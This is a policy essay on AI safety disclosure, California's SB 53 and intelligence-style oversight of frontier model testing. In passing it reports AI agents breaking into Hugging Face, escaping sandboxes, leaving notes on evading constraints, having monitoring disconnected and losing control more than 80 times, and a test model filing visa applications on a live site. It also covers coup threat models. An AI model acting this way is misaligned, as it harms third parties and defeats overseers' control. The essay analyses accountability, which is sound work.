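Experience with chemical disclosure also suggests that companies face more pressure when their figures can be compared. Journalists could name the worst polluters because every plant reported its emissions in the same way. SB 53 lets each AI developer summarize its risks in its own format, which makes developers difficult to rank even without redactions.

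The case of West, Texas, shows how confidential reporting can fail. A state office held the crucial fact, but the people who needed it didn't understand it, and the federal program that could have acted never received it. The same could happen when California's emergency officials receive a summary of a model's hacking ability, especially since the law doesn't clearly let them share it.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks to security rules in the chemical, nuclear and other industries for models for AI. Two of the three compliance systems it outlines would publicly name developers that failed to comply. California could start with something simpler, a public list of the large developers that have filed their summaries of in-house risk, so that anyone could see which company was missing. A list of plants in the chemical security program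 might have helped terrorists choose a target, but the large AI developers are already well known, so a foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing from a list of their names.

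## What accountability loses when disclosure is not public

A public list of filings would let people notice that an AI company had failed to report, but someone would still have to judge whether the failure mattered and act on it. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship with three stages: someone has to explain their conduct to an audience, the audience can ask questions and pass judgment, and consequences may follow. He doesn't regard transparency alone as accountability, because publishing a document doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will scrutinize it.

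### Learning, judging and acting

Confidential disclosure can be better than publication at the first stage because the people informed, though fewer, learn more. The company whose model broke into fourteen of twenty practice networks could give a regulator the exact score, the logs of each attempt and the software flaws the model used. It might tell the public only that the model has "substantial autonomous capability".

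Judging the score requires a standard, such as the company's promise to hold back any model that broke into more than half of the networks. An official who has only the score may miss the problem, much as Texas officials held the fertilizer company's inventory without acting on it. Many more people outside government could look for problems, but they have little evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have checked only to a limited extent whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public. Most frameworks also lack explicit numerical limits on risk, so a threshold as clear as "more than half" would be unusual.

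Secrecy probably does the most harm at the third stage. Bovens notes that the people who expose a problem often can't punish those responsible. An audit office can reveal waste, for example, but parliament has to put pressure on the minister, and it can do that only if the findings reach it. In California, the emergency officials who receive summaries of in-house risk may not be free to pass them to the attorney general, who can sue. Publication makes a fact available to everyone who might act on it, including people the legislature didn't anticipate.

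Even public disclosure may not lead to action. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, distinguishes "soft" accountability, in which an institution has to answer questions, from "hard" accountability, in which it can also face sanctions. In his example of American farm subsidies, a watchdog group invested heavily in making the government's data usable, and the results got a lot of press, but payments to large agribusinesses went up.

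### What each audience can do

When disclosures are public, researchers can compare a company's claims with its earlier ones, or with a competitor's, without asking permission. Arnold and Llerena observed that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many of the useful questions came from academics, online skeptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They asked how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the agents' instructions had pushed them toward cheating. No regulator would have invited such a mixed group to a confidential briefing. METR saw far more of Anthropic's evidence than these people saw of OpenAI's, but Anthropic had agreed to give METR access.

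Journalists can report when an AI company's conduct doesn't match its promises, and officials use that reporting. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials cited press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. They wrote that "facts already in the public record" suggested OpenAI may have broken state and federal law. Some of this reporting relied on unnamed insiders rather than on disclosures an AI law required of OpenAI, but a leak is more useful to reporters when they can compare it with a published promise.

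Business customers and investors also read safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that companies building on a model can use its developer's framework to identify the operational and legal risks they might inherit, and investors can use it to assess their own exposure. A large bank could get some of this information privately by refusing to buy until the developer answered its questions, but a clinic with forty employees couldn't. Big investors can also ask in confidence, although insider trading law may then stop them from selling their shares. If a damaging score is public, the share price can fall the same day without any official acting.

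Courts can order companies to hand over confidential documents, but someone first needs enough facts to bring a case. A case can also be based on a company's public promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading customers and the public with assurances that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them well. If OpenAI had given those assurances only to a regulator, it couldn't have misled its customers with them, though it might have deceived the regulator.

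Voters depend on publication more than anyone else because they don't receive confidential briefings. They also have to judge how officials act on disclosures. If a regulator does nothing after learning that a model crossed a limit, voters can hold the regulator responsible only if they eventually find out.

The European Commission can demand documents and Britain has its own testing institute, but most foreign governments have neither advantage. Kenya's health ministry, for example, would have to rely mainly on public evidence to judge whether an American model is safe enough for its hospitals. The halt to CAISI's reports in June 2026 risked leaving it with less of that evidence.

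### Promises that outsiders caught

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its version of the system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to publish information about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the card was missing. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was on the way.

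Google published its model card almost a month after the model, according to *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On April 28 Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but didn't name them. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", Fortune (2025) reported. Google said it was keeping its commitments and acknowledged that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release.

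Outsiders could catch this without inside information, since anyone who knows that a document is due can see that it's missing. In Fox's terms, Google faced soft accountability. It had to answer questions, but its promise was voluntary and it paid no penalty. A large developer that did the same today with a model covered by SB 53 would risk a fine.

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

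*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't, but conceded that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The company may be right about what it originally meant, but it explained this in the safety report released with the model, too late for anyone who had relied on the framework. SB 53 already lets companies write their own rules, and if they can also decide what those rules mean when they release a model, little is left to enforce.

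The Midas Project made a simpler accusation in September. In May OpenAI had published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. The company said it would give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra. The company assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under the older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control.

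OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It could argue that it assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, though SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments, and a reader would expect to find the tiers there.

Neither allegation seems to have led to a public enforcement action under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In September it announced a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The first page of the November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come up in the case, because the unfair competition law covers business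 practices that violate other laws.

The February dispute looks more important in hindsight. After the Hugging Face attack, experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard for models it used internally.

### Vague documents

A company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. The best evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Zhu checked whether the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would inform a reader of each material change. A change counted as silent if the account left it out or named only the general subject. For example, a company might say it had made its safeguards "less prescriptive" without identifying which ones.

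By this standard, 64 percent of material changes were silent. If partial mentions count as disclosure, the figure falls to 30 percent. The table uses the stricter standard and divides the revisions at January 1, 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | Silent changes before 2026 | Silent changes from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% |
| OpenAI | 57% | No revision traced |
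| Meta | No revision traced | 67% |
| Microsoft | No revision traced | 86% |
| Naver | No revision traced | 71% |
| All | 60% | 67% |

The overall increase is weak evidence about the effect of SB 53, because the two periods cover different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, and their figures moved in opposite directions. Zhu doesn't claim that the law caused the increase. AI models also did much of the coding, and no second person independently checked it. Still, the figures suggest that the duty to justify changes hasn't made revisions noticeably easier to follow.

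About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The share was 78 percent before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent afterward, so companies were loosening their frameworks well before California could fine them for violating one. Companies were also less likely to mention these changes than ones that strengthened a commitment.

Some of the loosening made companies' promises harder to check. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. It replaced the 2020 to 2024 baseline with "historical rates" and dropped the number, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document and didn't tell readers where they had gone in its account of the revision. It has since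 withdrawn three earlier versions of that document from public view.

xAI published no account at all of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. If SB 53 covers xAI, the missing justification looks like a possible breach, and anyone with the two versions could have found it.

Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. This would take little effort and tell a foreign intelligence service almost nothing new, because the old and new versions are normally already public. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but not of the largest one.

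Making the frameworks confidential wouldn't make them more precise unless a regulator insisted on precision. Confidentiality would also have made Zhu's study impossible, because only the companies and their regulators could have compared the versions.

### Candor and convenient tests

Publication may also make companies less frank. Lawyers who read California's complaint will notice how much it relies on OpenAI's own assurances, and some will advise their clients to give fewer. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. A mandatory rule reduces this unfairness because every company it covers has to report.

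Public disclosure doesn't help with mistakes that only a company's engineers know about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, near misses and the choice between a regulator and a neutral agency as separate design decisions. Legislators could therefore collect near misses in confidence, as aviation does, while still requiring companies to publish serious incidents.

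Companies can also choose tests that make their models look good. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, seemed closer to the American frontier in the company's own figures than in CAISI's evaluation. An outside tester can keep its questions secret and still publish the results. If a company must report when it releases a model, it may also rush its assessments to launch sooner. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that reporting at regular intervals would avoid this.

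The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded "No information found" for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents. From that entry, customers and other outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had no such framework or had one but hadn't published it.

### Secrets shared by a government and a few companies

A government normally restrains powerful companies, and independent companies can restrain a government by refusing or exposing its demands. Critics of secrecy worry that both checks weaken if only officials and a few companies know what the best models can do. The companies want contracts and permission to release their models, and the officials want access to those models, so each side has a reason to keep quiet about the other's misconduct. Nobody else can then see what they have agreed to.

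Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* takes this worry furthest, warning that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems on security grounds, and that in the extreme case one person could use millions of superintelligent AI systems to seize power. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a company that uses its in-house models to gain enormous economic and political power before outsiders notice. Konwinski (2026) raises a more ordinary concern in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that "Safety is error correction" and thinks that if frontier AI is open only to people with permission, fewer researchers will be able to find mistakes.

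A coup is a speculative danger, but milder abuses don't require superintelligence. An official could delay one company's model and approve a political ally's, or a company could stay silent when an agency used its model to spy on opposition politicians. To catch this, the public would mainly need to know who has access to which models, on what terms, and who decided, not how the models were trained or where the weights are kept. So most of the disclosures that matter most for preventing abuse of power would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service.

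Defenders of confidential disclosure reply that elected officials can act for the public. Most voters couldn't interpret the logs of a hacking test, and they already rely on officials to inspect aircraft and medicines. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies disclose what they know and government bodies check it. Officials can also check one another, since a state attorney general doesn't answer to the president and can investigate a company that the White House favors.

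California's case against OpenAI gives this reply some support. Rob Bonta, the state's elected attorney general, used his legal powers to question the company, which admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This would have been hard to learn from system cards.

But the same complaint shows how hard it can be for an official to act alone. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI may dispute this account in court. If it is accurate, even an official who could compel answers got little beyond what the company had already chosen to tell other people.

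The public knows about the 80 losses of control because Bonta put the number in a court filing. If an NSA official had learned it in a classified review, the official couldn't have published it, and voters would have had no way to tell whether the government had acted on it.

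## Oversight of secret activities as a model for AI regulation

Democracies faced the NSA official's problem in espionage long before AI. They let intelligence agencies keep secrets from voters, but give a few outsiders access to those secrets and some power to object. The United States built much of its system after 1975, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the CIA, the FBI and the NSA had spied on many Americans, including civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War.

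### Who watches the intelligence agencies

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can stop | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Intelligence activities, including covert operations | Nothing directly, though Congress can cut off funds | Unclassified reports; a secret only after a formal vote |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Government requests to conduct surveillance | Surveillance that needs its approval | Opinions that officials have declassified |
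| Inspectors general | Nearly all of one agency's records | Nothing | Unclassified versions of their reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programs | Nothing | Reports without the classified parts |
| Britain's judicial commissioners | Requests for surveillance warrants | Warrants, usually before they take effect | A yearly report, minus anything the prime minister removes |

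The president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Before the CIA starts a covert operation, such as secretly arming a rebel group, the president must normally approve it in writing and notify both committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may limit notice to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. Since 2010 he has also had to tell the other committee members, in general terms, that he restricted the notice.

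Eight politicians briefed in secret may not understand what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned about a secret surveillance program but couldn't consult his staff about it. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the program, let alone endorse it. A senator who was told that an AI model had broken into fourteen of twenty practice networks, and who couldn't consult staff, would also have trouble evaluating that result.

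Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978. According to Donohue (2021), its original job was to decide whether the government had probable cause to believe that a target was a foreign power or its agent. Normally only government lawyers appear before the court. Since 2015 the court has had to appoint an outside adviser with a security clearance when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. The adviser can argue against the government, for example by defending the privacy of people who don't know about the case.

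Officials must review the court's significant opinions and declassify as much of them as practicable. Just Security calls the released opinions an invaluable source because they typically describe a program, any violations and the legal reasoning. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) discusses one that revealed continuing violations by the FBI. But outsiders can't easily force a release. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the Supreme Court declined that year to consider whether the public has a constitutional right to read the opinions, with Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor dissenting.

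An inspector general works inside an agency and investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking. An intelligence employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents.

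Britain gives judges more control over individual decisions. After a minister signs a surveillance warrant, a judicial commissioner has to approve it. Commissioners must be current or former senior judges. In urgent cases the commissioner can decide up to three working days later. The minister can appeal a refusal to the chief commissioner but can't overrule it. With a few exceptions, such as bankruptcy, the prime minister can't dismiss a commissioner unless both houses of Parliament agree.

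### Can secrecy be democratic?

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a government may keep a policy secret only if the decision to keep it secret is public. Voters don't need to know where the police have hidden speed cameras, for example, but they should be able to debate whether the police may hide them.

Executive Order 14409 passes this test for the NSA's hacking benchmark because it discloses that the benchmark is classified, so anyone can object. It fails for the testing framework because it did not disclose that officials would keep the framework secret too.

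Thompson's rule is hard to apply when acknowledging that a secret exists would reveal the secret itself. If the government announced that it was withholding a report on a model that can shut down power grids, it would reveal that such a model exists. But Congress could still debate and publish general rules on what officials may withhold, for how long, and who checks them.

The political scientist Rahul Sagar doubts that judges and legislators can adequately oversee secret government activities. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he points out that judges, lacking expertise, tend to defer to intelligence officials, and that legislators depend on the executive for their information. Because these overseers also work in secret, the public can't tell whether they are diligent, partisan or inattentive. Appointing someone to watch them would raise the same problem again. Sagar therefore accepts leaks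 as a dangerous last resort. He would excuse a leaker who has clear evidence of serious wrongdoing, reveals no more than necessary, avoids disproportionate harm to security and gives their name.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, looks outside the usual institutions for substitutes for public scrutiny. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), she suggests that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies can also restrain secret activities because officials need their help. All three already have some role in AI. Anthropic argued with the Pentagon over military use of its models, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models. But an AI company is a weak substitute for public scrutiny when it needs those officials' goodwill to release its next product.

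Deeks' *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about how military and intelligence agencies use AI. The public can't see what these agencies do, and the agencies can't fully explain how their AI systems reach conclusions. Even an overseer with every clearance may therefore not get a good answer about why a system picked a particular target. Deeks has proposed regulating the riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert operations, with approval by senior officials and notice to Congress.

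Her concern also applies to the testing of commercial models. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA, which tests these models, is therefore also likely to use them. Its director might sincerely believe that a model is too dangerous to sell while wanting to keep it for the agency's own hackers. Someone who doesn't work for him should be able to examine that decision.

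### The telephone records program

The bulk collection of telephone records is a hard test for secret oversight because every branch of government had approved or reviewed the program before the public heard of it. The NSA began collecting records of Americans' calls in 2001. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. From 2006 the government relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation.

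An analyst could start with one suspicious number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 new contacts, the third step of a single search would reach:

75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

The FISC approved the program in 2006 and renewed it roughly every 90 days. In 2009 Judge Reggie Walton found that the NSA had been violating the court's orders by automatically checking new records against a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the court's standard of suspicion. For several months he made the agency ask the court's permission for nearly every search. But the judges heard only from the government, and until August 2013 none of them wrote a full explanation of why section 215 allowed the program.

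The intelligence committees knew about the program as well. Before Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011, officials prepared classified summaries for all members, but the House committee didn't circulate the 2011 one, so many newly elected members voted without seeing it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but he couldn't tell them what that interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no.

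People who suspected surveillance had little success in the ordinary courts. In early 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a different surveillance law after the government argued that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, according to The Nation's *How the Government Misled the Supreme Court on Warrantless Wiretapping*. The plaintiffs couldn't show that the NSA had monitored them, because that information was secret.

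In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, leaked a FISC order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over its customers' call records every day. Official statistics had listed about 200 business-records orders for 2012, but readers had no way to know that one order could cover millions of people.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then investigated whether the program was useful. In its January 2014 report, it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The program had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to a Somali militant group but wasn't planning an attack. By three votes to two, the board also concluded that section 215 didn't authorize the program.

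A federal appeals court in New York agreed in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). It held that "relevant" couldn't cover everyone's records just because some might be useful later. The government argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation by renewing section 215, but the court said legislators couldn't endorse an interpretation that most of them and the public didn't know about. It didn't decide whether the program was constitutional. Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, and in June 2015 Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection and created the FISC's outside advisers.

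Secret oversight thus worked fairly well at enforcing rules that the overseers had already accepted. It did much worse at examining whether the program was lawful or useful, questions that nobody with access had a strong reason to raise. An AI testing program could fail in the same way. Overseers might carefully check that officials return each model after 30 days without asking whether the reviews find anything the companies had missed.

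The leak was also far broader than the debate required, since a single court order would have exposed the telephone program. *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) repeats the estimate that Snowden stole 1.5 million documents, which China and Russia may have obtained. A safe way to report the program might have served the public better than silence or a leak of that size.

### Overseers whom the president can fire

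The oversight board that questioned the telephone program barely functioned after January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member (Hendrix, 2025), and the board needs three for a quorum, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group. Two of the removed members sued. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

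Judge Walton, who had reprimanded the NSA in 2009, ruled the removals unlawful in May 2025. He warned that unlimited power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) put his ruling on hold that summer. The law creating the board doesn't expressly protect its members from dismissal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). In November 2026 the Brennan Center was still urging the court to protect the board's independence (James, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

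Trump also fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but she didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

Explicit protection from removal might not have saved the board either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent that many independent agencies had relied on.

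Congress may still be able to protect an AI inspector general by requiring a separate board to approve any firing. In November 2026, an appeals court upheld a law that requires an advisory board's approval to fire the head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, finding it consistent with the president's constitutional powers (*Abramowitz v. Lake*; Pillard, 2026). However, a president might replace the board's members. It would be safer to give several bodies access to the same records, including some that work for Congress, so that firing one official wouldn't cut off everyone's access.

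### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would legally require notice to Congress. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee with no cosponsors, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers, using capabilities or other thresholds. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous behavior or abilities, including:

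- attempts by a model to deceive its operators, evade oversight or resist shutdown
- theft of weights, or attempted theft with a credible chance of success
- abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
- an ability to speed up AI research in ways that could threaten security or public safety
- near misses that only luck or an outsider prevented

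This is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident. The company in the earlier example would probably have to report its fourteen break-ins even if it kept the model in-house and nobody was hurt. It could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for failing to report, and the department could subpoena its records.

The department would have to inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days of receiving any other report. It would not have to give them the report itself. The list also favors the majority, because it includes six committee chairs but not the committees' senior minority members. A party that controlled both chambers would have eight of the ten places. Restricted notices of covert operations go to four members of each party. Congress should copy that balance,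 because members of the president's party have less reason to ask awkward questions.

The bill would exempt the reports from FOIA and bar governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer, except for violations of the reporting law itself. Officials could still act on a report to prevent harm, and prosecutors could use the same facts if they found them independently. Like the immunity in aviation's reporting system, these protections should encourage frank reports. They would also let a company tell the federal government that it had broken a safety promise, knowing that a state attorney general couldn't use the report against it.

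The White House started asking for incident reports without waiting for Congress. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the reporting process and announced that developers must immediately disclose such incidents. The announcement doesn't give Congress a right to the reports.

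### An oversight system for frontier AI

Congress could combine the strongest parts of intelligence oversight in one law on testing frontier models. Most of these parts already exist somewhere, but neither Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, nor Moran's bill contains many of them.

| Element | Where it exists now | AI Incident Reporting Act | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
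| Cleared committee staff | Congressional intelligence committees | Not included | Not included |
| Mandatory notice to Congress | Intelligence activities and covert operations | Yes, to ten leaders | Not included |
| Inspector general | The NSA, Commerce and other agencies | No specific role | No specific role |
| Opposing advocate | The FISC, in some cases | Not included | Not included |
| Whistleblower channel | Intelligence staff; some AI staff under SB 53 | Not included | Not included |
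| Unclassified statistics | Surveillance; California's incident summaries | Not included | Not included |
| Expiry date | Several surveillance laws | Not included | Not included |

Suppose the NSA tests the company's model, sees it break into fourteen of the twenty networks and asks for a delay. Under a better law, the agency would have to notify the intelligence and commerce committees within seven days, including the senior member from each party. Each committee would have at least two cleared staff members who can read a test log, so that no one ends up in Rockefeller's position. The intelligence committees could argue that they already have a right to this information because the NSA is an intelligence agency, but officials could reply that testing a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity. Congress should settle the point in the text of the law.

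The NSA's inspector general could already examine the program without a new law. A statute should still name one inspector general to lead, because the program also involves the Treasury, CISA and the White House, and none of their watchdogs can easily see all of it. De Mooy proposes that reviewers who fail to make required public disclosures should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. She also wants a public log of every waiver or extension, so that people without clearances could see when a deadline was missed.

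An opposing advocate would have a different job here than at the FISC. If the NSA wants to hold back a model that the company wants to sell, each will argue its own side. The danger is greater when they agree, for example to keep a bad score secret and release the model anyway. In that case, a cleared advocate should argue for warning the public or delaying the release. The advocate should also be able to take a disagreement to the committees, since the NSA director could otherwise ignore it. Congress could go further and require a judge to approve any delay longer than 30 days, as Britain does for warrants.

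Whistleblowers at intelligence contractors can take classified complaints to an inspector general, but an AI company that volunteers a model for testing may not count as a contractor. An engineer there who saw an official misuse the model might have no clearly protected way to report it. SB 53 covers violations of California's law, not misconduct by the NSA. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI company employees more generally from retaliation. Congress should also give them an explicit right to take classified information to the lead inspector general and the committees.

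In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies complained that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into advanced models. Yet they listed whistleblower protections among measures beyond their minimum demands. The telephone case suggests that these protections should be among the minimum demands, because even diligent overseers often know only what the agencies tell them.

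Congress could model AI statistics on the director of national intelligence's yearly reports, which give the numbers of surveillance orders and people affected. The AI reports should separately count models, days of delay, restrictions and objections by the advocate. A single total for "reviews" could leave out as much as the count of business-records orders did before 2013.

The overseers should publish conclusions as well as numbers. However, Klein, who once chaired the oversight board, warns that foreign agencies can now use language models to guess redacted text from the length of the black box and the surrounding sentences. He recommends a Canadian technique that replaces the secret words with a general description in square brackets. A public report on the company might then read, "The model broke into [more networks than the company's own limit allowed]." This would show that the company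 had broken its promise without revealing the score to a foreign service. Klein wants the overseer to write the bracketed words and the agency to check only that they are unclassified. The same rule would suit outside reviews of AI companies.

Finally, the law should expire after about three years unless Congress renews it. The 2015 deadline forced legislators to vote on the telephone program when the public knew enough about it to care. But an expiry date does much less good if officials can keep the evidence secret until after the vote. In March 2026 the FISC criticized how agencies searched for Americans' messages under section 702, another surveillance law, but approved the surveillance for another year, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. In May senators asked to receive the court's opinion within 15 days so they could read it before voting on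 the law's renewal, The American Prospect (2026) reported.

In September, officials also missed the legal deadline for declassifying the opinion (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). EPIC has since sued to obtain it. The group says the court's order is now the only legal document that keeps the program running, so the surveillance has outlasted the statute. An AI law that lets the government delay models should therefore end that authority on its expiry date, even for reviews already under way, or earlier if officials don't publish the yearly report.
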